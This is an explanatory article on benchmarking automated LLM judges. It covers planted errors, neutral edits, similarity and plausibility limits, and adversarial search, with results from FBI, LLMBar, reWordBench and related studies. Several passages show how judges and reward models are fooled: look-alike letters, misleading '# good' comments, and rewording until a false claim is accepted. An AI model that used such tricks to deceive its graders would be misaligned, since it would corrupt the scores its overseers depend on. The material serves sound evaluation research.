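# Adversarial search for hard-to-detect perturbations in benchmarks of automated judges

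## Testing a judge with errors planted on purpose

An automated judge is a language model that grades text, usually the output of another language model. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, decide whether a new model is ready for release, and score training examples for the next model. Mistakes in the grades affect all of these decisions, so researchers test the judges too. A common test puts a known error into a good answer and records whether the judge notices. If judges catch such errors too easily, the test stops being informative. Some researchers then search for edits that the judge misses and that leave the answer plausible. This is called adversarial search because it works against the judge.

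### What a judge does

In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define a judge's evaluation as the text that a model generates from the material to be assessed and a context, which is usually a prompt template. The prompt is part of the judge, so the same model with a different prompt is a different judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 deliberately difficult pairs of answers under several prompts. GPT-4 picked the better answer in 73.1% of cases with a bare instruction, and in 80.8% when the prompt also listed some general rules for comparing answers.

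The prompt also specifies the form of the verdict. A judge of news summaries may rate each summary from 1 to 5 on several named qualities, answer a yes/no question such as whether the article supports a given sentence, or pick the better of two summaries, with or without the option of a tie.

### Why human preferences make a weak answer key

To test a judge, a researcher needs to know the right verdict for each item. The researcher can ask annotators which of two answers they prefer and count how often the judge agrees, but annotators often disagree with each other. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two widely used sets of compared answers, and put chance agreement at 50%. They argue that many of the pairs have no objective difference in quality, and the label may record only that someone liked the longer answer.

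As a rough estimate, suppose that two annotators agree on 66% of pairs and that each independently picks the truly better answer with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.66, which gives p of about 0.78. A judge that was always right would then score about 78% against one annotator's labels, and nobody could tell its "errors" from those of a worse judge. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting their benchmark, LLMBar, to pairs in which one answer objectively follows the instruction and the other does not. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of these. The restriction required manual work on all 419 pairs.

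Reference texts written by professionals are not a reliable answer key either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues, who work for a vendor of evaluation tools, checked 98 reference notes of medical consultations against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

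Planting an error is another way to get an answer key. The benchmark's builder takes an answer, makes one change that damages it, and keeps both versions. Because the builder made the damaged version worse, the benchmark treats that verdict as correct and uses it as the gold label. The idea comes from mutation testing in software engineering, where engineers put known defects into a program to see whether its tests catch them. Mohammadi (2026) notes in *trajectory-judge* that engineers have done this for half a century.

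The label is correct only if the edit makes the answer worse. The original can have flaws if the judge only has to prefer it or give it a higher score, but it must be sound if the judge has to accept or reject it, because the judge may be right to reject a flawed original. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), which planted errors in the recorded actions of AI agents working on patient records, therefore started only from action records that had passed both the grader of an existing benchmark and a stricter rule-based checker.

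### A worked example

Take an invented trial report. The trial enrolled 60 patients, 40 of them completed it, and 28 of those 40 recovered. A language model summarises the report, and a judge checks the summary against it. The summary contains this sentence:

"Of the 40 patients who completed, 28 recovered."

The benchmark builder changes it to:

"Of the 40 patients enrolled, 28 recovered."

The edited sentence keeps both numbers and reads just as well, but it no longer accounts for 20 patients. A reader would now take 70% as the recovery rate among everyone who entered the trial, while the report documents recovery in only 28 of 60, or 47%. This is a planted error, an edit that makes an answer worse in a known way, so that a sound judge should notice it.

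Replacing "completed" with "finished" would have kept the meaning the same. Such an edit is neutral because it leaves quality unchanged, so a sound judge should not change its verdict. Whether an edit is neutral depends on the source. If all the enrolled patients had completed the trial, changing "completed" to "enrolled" would also be neutral. Other papers make the same distinction in different terms. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) separates "label-changing" from "meaning-preserving" variations, and *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) separates directional from invariant changes.

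A judge's miss rate is the share of planted errors it fails to detect, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound answers in which it reports an error. If a judge accepts 30 of 100 summaries that each contain a planted error and rejects 10 of 100 sound ones, its miss rate is 30% and its false alarm rate is 10%. What counts as a miss depends on the kind of verdict the judge gives. A judge that accepts or rejects summaries misses an error when it accepts the edited summary. A judge that gives scores misses it when it scores the edited summary at least as high as the original, and a judge that compares the two misses it when it doesn't prefer the original.

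Neither rate means much alone. Mohammadi planted errors in the work of a simulated customer-support agent and gave the records to a small judge, an 8-billion-parameter model. It flagged 99% of the faulty records, a miss rate of 1%. It also flagged all 100 of the correct ones. Mohammadi and Ghafouri both report a single figure that exposes this, which they call paired discrimination:

discrimination = share of faulty versions flagged − share of their originals flagged

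This score equals 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate, with false alarms counted on the same originals. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored −0.01, so it told the altered versions from the originals no better than chance.

The rates also depend on what information the judge is given. Without the trial report, a judge cannot tell which of the two sentences about the 40 patients is true. Ghafouri measured this effect with six judges. When the judges were given the agent's actions but not the data the record system returned, they flagged 39% of correct records. When they were also given the data, they flagged 7%, and discrimination rose by 0.39. For misreported clinical values, the closest match to the trial summary, discrimination rose by 0.64.

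### FBI: errors written by a model and checked by people

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced FBI, an early benchmark of this type. It contains 2,400 edited answers to 500 prompts. Planted errors appear in 1,884 of the answers, and the other 516 have neutral edits.

The planted errors fall into 22 categories under four abilities:

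- Long-form writing: for example, spelling mistakes, a muddled order of events or vague passages.
- Factual accuracy: for example, a wrong name, a wrong number, a negated fact or the removal of a critical one.
- Instruction following: for example, doing less than the prompt asks or ignoring the required format.
- Reasoning: for example, a slip in a calculation, a wrong formula or incorrect units.

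The change from "completed" to "enrolled" would belong under factual accuracy, in the category that replaces a fact with a similar but incorrect one.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers and then the planted errors, following separate instructions for each category and explaining each edit. The researchers read a quarter of the output in each category and revised the instructions until they were satisfied. Then students with a background in the field checked every edit against the original answer and marked it as valid, invalid or neutral. They had to check because the model sometimes made a different change from the one requested, or explained an error it hadn't put into the text. Some of the neutral edits came from this review. The rest were paraphrases by another model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, and people checked a sample of those.

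Doddapaneni and colleagues tested five models as judges, under several prompts. When the judge gave scores, they counted a miss if the planted error left the score unchanged. When it compared two answers, they counted a miss if it did not choose the original, and they ran every pair in both orders because judges tend to favour one position. When it had the original as a reference answer, they counted a miss if it gave the edited version a perfect score. The table shows some of the results in per cent. The last column gives the share of neutral edits that changed the verdict or, when the judge had a reference, led it to give less than a perfect score.

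| Judge and task | Missed: long-form | Missed: factual | Missed: instructions | Missed: reasoning | Neutral edits penalised or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, score with explanation | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 29 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, score with rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, comparison on a named quality, with rules | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 28 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, score against a reference | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 37 |
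| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, score against a reference | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 87 |

Even the best models missed more than half of the planted errors on average. The last row shows why the neutral edits matter. Llama-3-70B-Instruct seems almost perfect at catching errors, but it was strict with everything and gave full marks to only 13% of the neutral edits.

Doddapaneni and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4-Turbo did better with a simple scoring prompt than with a detailed rubric. The neutral edits cast doubt on this. Subtracting the miss rate and the last column from 100 puts the simple prompt ahead on long-form writing (14 points to 11), but the rubric ahead on factual accuracy (23 to 17) and reasoning (63 to 46). This comparison is rough because the neutral edits are pooled across all four task types, but it suggests that the rubric mainly made the judge less likely to change any score. The rubric's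 scale of 1 to 3 left little room for small deductions, and a scale of 1 to 5 helped slightly.

In some misses, the judge mentioned the error but didn't deduct marks for it. When GPT-3.5-Turbo reread the explanations behind unchanged scores, it found a mistake mentioned in some of them, though most of the missed errors stayed undetected. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. A judge of the trial summary might likewise remark on the word "enrolled" and still award full marks. The benchmark counts that as a miss, which is reasonable if only the score goes into a leaderboard.

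FBI found that GPT-4-Turbo was the best judge in the tests without a reference, but this may be partly due to its also being the writer and editor. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations with planted flaws, tested how much such an overlap matters. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges when it had also generated the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 hardly moved.

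### BabelJudge: errors made by fixed rules

Manual review is the expensive part of FBI. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, does without it by using edits so simple that the damage should be certain, an approach he calls "gold-labelling by degradation". A program applies five rules to a reference answer:

- drop the last sentences
- shuffle the sentences
- change the numbers
- remove names
- repeat sentences as padding, so that the worse answer is also the longer one.

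Each rule has two levels of severity, and the judge compares the original with the edited version in both orders.

Rules take little effort to apply and anyone can repeat them exactly, but they are crude. The number rule could change the 40 patients to 43, which a judge can easily check against the report, but none of the five rules would replace "completed" with "enrolled". KC acknowledges that the set leaves out subtler errors. The rules also don't always damage a text. Deleting the last sentence of a summary may remove nothing important, and the number rule can't change a text without digits.

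The published test used only one judge, a compressed 4-bit version of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Excluding ties, it preferred the original in 81.5% of English comparisons, 83.5% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. When the order of the two answers was swapped, its verdict stayed the same for only 48% of Swahili items. KC calculates a reliability score by taking a weighted average of accuracy and order consistency, then reducing it for position bias and for a preference for padding. The Swahili score is (0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.48) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.08) = 0.55, compared with 0.71 for Hindi. The padding penalty applies only when a judge prefers the padded answer more than half the time, so it didn't affect any of the four languages.

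With ten reference answers per language, these differences are indications at most, and they are weak evidence about the much stronger models now used as judges. Hassell and colleagues tested two of those models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on errors that other language models had written. The two judges missed between 31% and 37% of the errors in MT-Bench conversations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they missed between 32% and 59%, although they correctly judged 96% to 98% of the unedited answers. Some of these misses may be edits that did no real harm, because a model, not a person, had validated them. Replacing one editing model with another changed the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points on average, so a miss rate depends on the edits as well as the judge.

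### When the judges catch nearly everything

Current judges still miss many planted errors, but the miss rate varies widely by type of error and is now close to zero for some. In Ghafouri's test, the judges caught 99% of swapped units but 49% of misreported values. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of judge on pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with a planted flaw. When the flaw was an addition or alteration, the judges ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design and counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. One of Mohammadi's judges, with 14 billion parameters, flagged all 200 errors of four types and none of 100 correct records, but it caught only 18% of the invented promises at the end of a reply.

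Errors that every judge catches are useless for comparing judges. Tang and colleagues dropped 118 of 821 pairs because all judges gave the same verdict on them, and such a pair "carries zero information about relative judge ability". Errors that judges rarely miss are also of little help. Suppose one judge misses four of 400 planted errors and another misses eight. If the judges err independently, the gap between 1% and 2% is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A benchmark would need about 1,200 planted errors for the same gap to reach two standard errors.

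Adding more edits of the same type is therefore a slow remedy, so benchmark builders look for harder edits. Tang and colleagues designed theirs to be harder by asking for flaws that are difficult to spot by surface inspection. They also generated the good and bad conversations separately, because a judge that compares two otherwise identical texts can go straight to the one difference. The alternative is to search for hard edits by producing many candidates, showing them to a judge and keeping those it gets wrong. Zeng and colleagues selected the harder part of LLMBar this way in 2023, using judges based on ChatGPT. For the trial summary, it would mean rewording the sentence about the 40 patients again and again until the judge accepts a false version.

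## Deciding what the search may change and what counts as success

Before the search starts, the benchmark builder has to decide which edits it may make, how much damage an edit must do and how natural the result must look. If the search is scored only on whether the judge accepts the trial summary, it can succeed by leaving the sentence unchanged or by making a harmless edit, such as changing "28 recovered" to "28 had recovered", which the judge should accept. Neither result shows a weakness in the judge.

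### The search as a constrained problem

For planted errors, the task is:

choose b from E(a) to maximise M(b),
subject to Q(a) − Q(b) ≥ d, S(a, b) ≥ s and P(b) ≥ p

In the trial example, the symbols have these meanings:

- a is the original answer, which contains the sentence "Of the 40 patients who completed, 28 recovered."
- E(a) is the set of answers that the allowed edits can produce. The builder might let the search replace or delete up to three words in one sentence, but not touch the numbers.
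- b is one of these edited answers, such as the version with "Of the 40 patients enrolled".
- M(b) is the probability that the judge misses the error. Judges can give different verdicts on the same text, so the builder estimates it from repeated runs. If the judge accepts b in seven runs out of ten, the estimate is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.14.
- Q is quality, and d is the smallest loss that counts. Here, the loss is the false recovery rate of 70% instead of 47%.
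- S is similarity to the original, and s is the minimum. One simple measure is the share of distinct words that the two sentences have in common: six out of nine, or 0.67.
- P is plausibility, and p is the minimum. It could be the share of readers who find nothing odd in the edited summary when they don't have the report.

For neutral edits, quality has to stay the same and the search looks for a change in the verdict:

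choose b from E(a) to maximise V(a, b),
subject to Q(b) = Q(a), S(a, b) ≥ s and P(b) ≥ p

V is the difference between the judge's scores for the two versions or, for a judge that accepts or rejects, the probability that the verdict changes. For example, replacing "completed" with "finished" meets the quality condition, so the search succeeds if the judge accepts one version and rejects the other.

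Some researchers use a single goal instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, searched for texts on which people and an automatic evaluator would strongly disagree, with a strong language model standing in for the people. This goal covers both bad texts with high scores and good texts with low scores. But if the stand-in makes a mistake that the evaluator doesn't, the search counts that as a success too. Separate limits still carry this risk when a model estimates Q, but they let researchers check the quality loss on its own.

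### The error has to matter

Less harmful edits are often harder to notice, so a search for missed errors tends to select edits that do the least damage the rules allow. The value of d therefore largely determines how serious the selected errors are. If 41 patients had enrolled in the trial instead of 60, the word "enrolled" would still be wrong, but few readers would care that a judge had missed it, because the recovery rate would only fall from 70% to 68%.

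Nothing measures Q directly. A workable rule is to write down the false conclusion a reader would draw and set a margin for it, such as a recovery rate that is wrong by at least ten percentage points.

Quality also depends on what the judge's rubric rewards. When Hassell and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on MT-Bench conversations, their planning software left out edits that changed an answer's length. The rubric rewarded depth, so a shorter answer might have deserved a lower score. The judge caught none of the edits that broke a format requirement. That may be a blind spot, but the judge would also miss them if the rubric gave format no weight.

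### Similarity scores can overlook a reversal

The similarity limit stops the search from rewriting the whole summary and makes it clear which change the judge missed. It doesn't show whether a change preserves the meaning. "Recovery occurred in 28 of the 40 who finished" means the same as the original sentence, but the two share only five of their 12 distinct words, a similarity of 0.42. The false version scores 0.67.

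Builders often use embeddings instead of counting words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the model represents the texts similarly. These scores also depend heavily on wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a software check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged rewrites with a similarity below 0.60. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96. All 56 harmful edits in the test scored above 0.83, so the check caught none of them. The scores were least useful for changed quantities and for weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must".

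Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. The models did better on a larger set of sentences, where paraphrases that people had rated as nearly equivalent to the original scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases. With looser paraphrases, the negation scored higher about half the time.

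Long passages make the problem worse because a small change makes up a smaller share of the text. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) had already described this weakness in metrics based on BERT, an earlier language model.

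This does little harm for planted errors, because the builder checks the loss of quality separately. It is a serious problem for neutral edits if the builder treats high similarity as proof that the meaning is unchanged. The builder will then label some reversals of meaning "neutral", and the benchmark will count a judge's correct rejection as a mistake.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, since reversals of meaning can score higher than true paraphrases. Raising the threshold can also make the benchmark easier. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tested medical models on reworded questions about images, set its threshold at 0.90 and noted that a stricter one would remove more of the cases where models fail.

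Embeddings do carry some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest models ranked the paraphrase as closer in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where 50% is chance. These figures are rough because there were only ten pairs per condition. Replacing the embeddings with a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another didn't help, as that model scored 53% on newly written texts.

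### A fluent text can still be implausible

A fluency score typically measures how probable each word of a text is according to a language model. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) tested two such scores on random sequences of common four-word phrases. Both scores were higher for this nonsense than for the reference text in open-ended writing, but not in translation or summarisation.

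A grammatical sentence can also be absurd, such as "Of the 40 patients enrolled, 52 recovered." An edit can also clash with the rest of the answer. If the next sentence of the summary mentions that 20 of the 60 patients dropped out, a judge can tell that the word "enrolled" is wrong without opening the report. The builder should therefore test the plausibility of the whole answer, using readers or a model without access to the original version.

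Meaningless strings can also sway some judges, as *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes, but an answer that contains one fails the plausibility test.

### Neutral edits and edits that preserve a ranking

Few edits leave quality exactly the same. Putting quotation marks around an answer doesn't change its meaning, but a judge could reasonably deduct points for style. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by making the same change to both a better and a worse answer. Both lose equally in style, so the better answer should still score higher, even if both scores fall.

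They applied 28 such transformations to an existing benchmark and tested ten reward models, which developers use to score or compare answers, often while training another model. For two of these models, the table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the better answer before and after the transformations, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scores each answer | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, compares two answers |
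|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and answers | 91 → 92 | 95 → 95 |
| One random word deleted from the prompt and each answer | 91 → 89 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
| Mathematics: answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| Python code: "# bad" added to both answers | 93 → 93 | 99 → 99 |
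| Python code: "# bad" added to the better answer, "# good" to the worse | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |

The largest drops come from edits that may not be neutral. Adding "# bad" to both programs treats them equally and has almost no effect on these two models. Labelling the better program "bad" and the worse one "good" doesn't change what either program does, but a misleading comment is itself a defect. The test with swapped formats is more convincing. In the original benchmark, the correct solution always had its result in a box and the wrong one always had it under a heading, so a model could do well by learning the format.

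Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their transformations may not preserve meaning. For example, when they converted text to speech and back, "Dolphin and shark" became "Dolphin in Shark". For this and two other transformations they required a similarity of at least 0.7, which offers little protection against reversals of meaning. Some of the measured drop may therefore come from damaged answers. They designed all the edits without targeting a particular model and expect a targeted search to cause larger drops.

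A builder also has to separate the effect of an edit from ordinary variation between runs. Hassell and colleagues measured that variation by running each judge several times on the unedited item. On Search Arena, a set of paired answers to questions that need a web search, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its preference in about 5% of repeated runs and in 10.5% of cases after a neutral edit, so random variation could explain about half of the changes seen after edits. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, changed its preference in less than 0.5% of repeated runs but in 14% to 16% of cases after a neutral edit, so the edits caused almost all of those changes.

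Stability is useful only in a judge that can also tell good answers from bad ones, since a judge that always gives the same score passes every neutral test. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat questions, this cut the drop in accuracy from 17 to 9 points, but accuracy on the unedited questions also fell, from 71% to 66%.

### Hard to detect for whom?

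The objective M(b) measures difficulty only for the target judge, and other judges may find the same edit easy. In the GSM8K mathematics test by Hassell and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 68% of the errors written by one editing model, while Gemma 3 4B caught 9%. A search against Gemma would have found errors it missed almost anywhere, but many of them would not have been hard for DeepSeek.

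The changes people notice also differ from the changes that affect a model's output. Readers can't tell look-alike letters apart, but computers store them as different characters, and substituting them brought both models in the table close to chance. Swapping "withhold" and "administer" reverses an instruction, which anyone comparing the two versions would see, but it hardly changes the similarity score.

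Whether a human reader notices the error depends on their knowledge, time and access to the source. A lay reader may pass over "Of the 40 patients enrolled" because the sentence sounds complete. A trial statistician is more likely to check which patients the 40 refers to. The lay reader could also find the error with enough time and the report open.

A search that makes a text harder for the target judge may change nothing that people notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined attacks optimised to draw harmful answers from a model, with an automated judge rating the harm. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the optimisation went on. The researchers suggest the attacks may exploit noise specific to the judge.

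The builder should therefore say which kind of difficulty the benchmark is meant to measure. An error that most readers catch and the judge misses is strong evidence against the judge. A builder who claims that the errors would also get past human reviewers has to test that on human reviewers. If experts still deny that there is an error after someone points it out, the gold label is in doubt and the item provides little evidence about the judge.

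### The judge needs the evidence

A test is fair only if the judge has access to the evidence that the edited answer is wrong. Without the trial report, even a very capable judge would have no basis for rejecting the word "enrolled", and a search would find "misses" immediately.

Ghafouri's results on patient records had already suggested that evidence matters. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied this across seven public datasets by running the same judges with the same instructions and changing only the material that came with the answer. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its sources didn't give a figure. The judge found nothing wrong in three runs without the sources, but when it was given them, it pointed to a passage that gave a price per square foot.

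Better judges did not make up for missing sources. The team tested three judges on 1,100 human-labeled claims and calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors found and the share of correct claims left unflagged. Balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The team also used RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked the errors, and calculated F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that were real. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without the sources, while the weakest judge with the sources scored 0.336.

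The kind of material matters too. The next table shows results, in per cent, for one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sentences from news summaries. The reference is a human-written summary of the same article. The miss rate in the second row is calculated from the other two figures.

| Material given with the summary | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 80 | 57 |
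| Reference summary | 5 | 85 | 55 |
| Article | 16 | 31 | 77 |
| Article and reference summary | 7 | 70 | 62 |

Without the article, the judge missed few errors because it flagged nearly everything. If a search recorded only misses, the judge would look stronger without the article than with it. Adding the reference summary removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues think the judge objected to correct sentences that the reference did not cover. On questions with a single correct answer, however, a reference worked better than the source. Balanced accuracy was 92% with the reference answer, 85% with the source and 65% with neither.

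Giving the judge an unrelated source document made it report more errors, both real and false. On RAGTruth questions, it found 61% of the marked errors when given no source, 76% with an unrelated source and 92% with the right one. The number of false reports per sound answer was 12.4 with no source, 20.9 with an unrelated source and 7.5 with the right one.

When the judge saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source text, it found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it saw the full source. This suggests a check for the trial summary. If a judge misses the word "enrolled" when it has the full report, the builder can run it again with only the passage about enrolment. If it then catches the error, the difficulty was in finding the passage.

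A judge given the source may not use it. Adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0% on summaries of long documents. On two sets of translations from English, it lowered the share of errors detected by 7 to 11 points.

The results for the news summaries and the shares of RAGTruth errors found are less certain because the researchers used a small language model to judge whether each complaint matched a marked error, and no person checked its output. Under a stricter matching rule, a 26-point gain from the source on RAGTruth became a 3-point loss. The results for the 1,100 claims and the F1 scores don't depend on this model. The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in a private repository before the runs. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their thresholds.

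### Writing the rules down for each type of edit

General limits are hard to apply consistently to thousands of candidates. In MAWILE, the testing tool by Hassell and colleagues, each type of edit is an "operator" with a written specification of what it changes, when it applies, how it produces the edit, what should happen to the verdict and how to validate the result. The built-in catalogue has 16 neutral operators and seven that plant errors. Some of the neutral ones change the judge's prompt or rubric instead of the answer.

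An operator for the trial summary could look like this:

- **Change:** replace the word that identifies the group a number refers to.
- **Applies when:** the source gives different sizes for the two groups, and the swap changes the reported rate by at least ten percentage points.
- **Expected verdict:** reject the summary, or give it a lower score than the original.
- **Validation:** confirm from the source that the new sentence is false, that nothing else has changed and that the summary doesn't contradict itself.

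The conditions for use can exclude many candidates. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) left out questions where it was unclear which part a "not" would apply to, and sentence structures that its rules couldn't handle. It kept 105,048 of 126,756 constructed pairs, or 83%. The selection did not depend on whether a model answered correctly.

The expected verdict also depends on which answers the judge compares. MAWILE doesn't plant errors when a judge compares answers from two different systems, because the damaged answer may still be the better one. This problem doesn't arise when the judge compares a damaged answer with its original, as in FBI. For judges that give scores, MAWILE skips answers that already have the lowest score, since their scores can't fall.

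The builder also has to decide in advance how large a score change counts as a changed verdict. In their MT-Bench example, Hassell and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 10. They treated a one-point change after a neutral edit as stable and any decrease after a planted error as a detection, so a one-point drop counted in the judge's favour in both cases.

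## Generating many edits and keeping those the judge misses

The simplest search generates many candidate edits and keeps those the target judge misses, without using the judge's verdicts to write better edits. Builders of other datasets had already filtered in a similar way, for example with AFLite, which removes items that are too easy for simple classifiers.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a builder wants hard errors for a judge that accepts or rejects summaries like the one about the 40 patients.

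1. Choose the original answers. People should check them first, and the judge should accept them. If it rejects an original, its rejection of the edited version doesn't show that it noticed the edit. The rejected originals still count towards its false alarm rate.
2. Decide who writes the edits. People can write subtle errors, but slowly. A language model writes thousands cheaply, but it tends to repeat the same few patterns. The edits can also come from fixed rules, as in BabelJudge. For the trial summary, a model might return "Of the 40 patients enrolled, 28 recovered", "Of the 60 patients who completed, 28 recovered" and "Of the 40 patients who completed, 28 improved". The last of these may not be an error at all.
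3. Decide how many edits to write for each answer. If the judge misses each edit with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, a single edit gets past it 5% of the time, and at least one of 20 edits does so 64% of the time. It also makes sense to limit how many edits of the same answer enter the benchmark, because they probably owe their difficulty to the same cause.
4. Run the judge. A judge that compares two answers should see them in both orders, and a judge whose verdicts vary needs several runs. If its temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the output) is zero, repeated runs give nearly identical verdicts and add little.
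5. Set the threshold. The builder can keep an edit after a single miss, after a majority of misses or only if the judge misses it every time. A low threshold keeps more items, including many that the judge usually catches.
6. Have people inspect the survivors. The filter keeps every edit that the judge accepts, including those it is right to accept. Inspectors should discard or repair these. A repaired item needs another run of the judge, because the old verdicts applied to different wording.
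7. Draw a control set at random from the candidates before filtering, and have people inspect it in the same way. Record how many candidates remain after each step.

The search budget is ten edits and 40 judge calls per summary, because the judge runs four times on each edit. For 200 summaries, that comes to 8,000 verdicts.

### LLMBar: wrong answers that look better than the right ones

Zeng and colleagues followed most of these steps in 2023 to build the adversarial part of LLMBar. Their wrong answers are not small edits of the right ones. Each item has an instruction, an answer that follows it, and another answer that doesn't follow it but often looks more polished or detailed. They produced the wrong answers in four ways:

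- Neighbor (134 items): they searched a dataset for an instruction that was close to the original but different enough to need another answer. A weak model with seven billion parameters answered the original instruction. The wrong answer was the dataset's own reply to the neighbouring instruction, which came from a stronger model or a person.
- GPTInst (92 items): GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", the wrong answer explains "bigger fish to fry".
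- GPTOut (47 items): GPT-4 wrote the wrong answer directly, with instructions to make it look correct but be unhelpful. Most attempts failed because the answer was either correct or obviously wrong.
- Manual (46 items): the researchers wrote the items themselves. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right answer mentions the independence referendum in a single sentence. The wrong one describes the region's culture, economy and politics at length but never mentions the vote.

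The filter consisted of four judges based on ChatGPT. Each compared the two answers in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per candidate. Zeng and colleagues kept a candidate only if four or fewer of those verdicts were right.

This threshold also lets through items on which the judges' verdicts change with the order of the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, so four such judges would give four right verdicts and four wrong ones, and the candidate would stay. This may have happened often, since ChatGPT's choice depended on the order in about 46% of cases when it later judged the finished adversarial set with a plain prompt.

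Zeng and colleagues then checked the surviving candidates by hand and corrected or discarded the faulty ones. One item was to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The weak model had answered 144, and the rival answer explained the general formula. At least half of the verdicts had favoured the formula, which was reasonable because 144 is wrong. The researchers changed the 144 to 96 and kept the item. The same judges might have picked the corrected answer, so the filter's verdicts don't show that the final item is hard.

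Some labels remain debatable. For the request "Make up a nickname for me", one answer first asks the user for an interesting fact, and the other offers "Nickname". The benchmark labels the first answer as better, on the grounds that nobody would accept "Nickname" as a real nickname.

LLMBar has 100 "natural" items in addition to its 319 adversarial ones. Zeng and colleagues took these from existing sets of human preferences and filtered them by hand, without a judge. They removed pairs with no objective difference in quality, such as two equally valid replies to a prompt that asks for any yes/no question.

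The 94% agreement between experts comes from a sample of 80 items. Two of the paper's authors, who had not curated the benchmark, labelled each item. They agreed on 18 of 20 natural items and 57 of 60 adversarial ones (95%). With only 60 adversarial items, the true agreement rate on them could plausibly be between about 86% and 98%.

### How judges scored on LLMBar

The table shows the percentage of items on which each judge picked the right answer, averaged over both answer orders. The language models were prompted only to choose an answer. The last row is a reward model, which scores each answer separately. Random guessing would give 50%.

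| Judge | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 73.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 60.7 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76.0 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0 | 32.6 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 32.0 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0 | 38.0 |

The adversarial figures give each of the four subsets equal weight. Counting every item equally would put GPT-4 at 71.2% instead of 73.1%, because it did worst on Neighbor, the largest subset.

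ChatGPT scored low partly because the filter kept items that judges based on ChatGPT tended to get wrong. But the filter didn't use LLaMA-2 or the reward model, and both also scored far below 50%. They too seem to favour polished answers, so much of the difficulty probably comes from how Zeng and colleagues produced the wrong answers.

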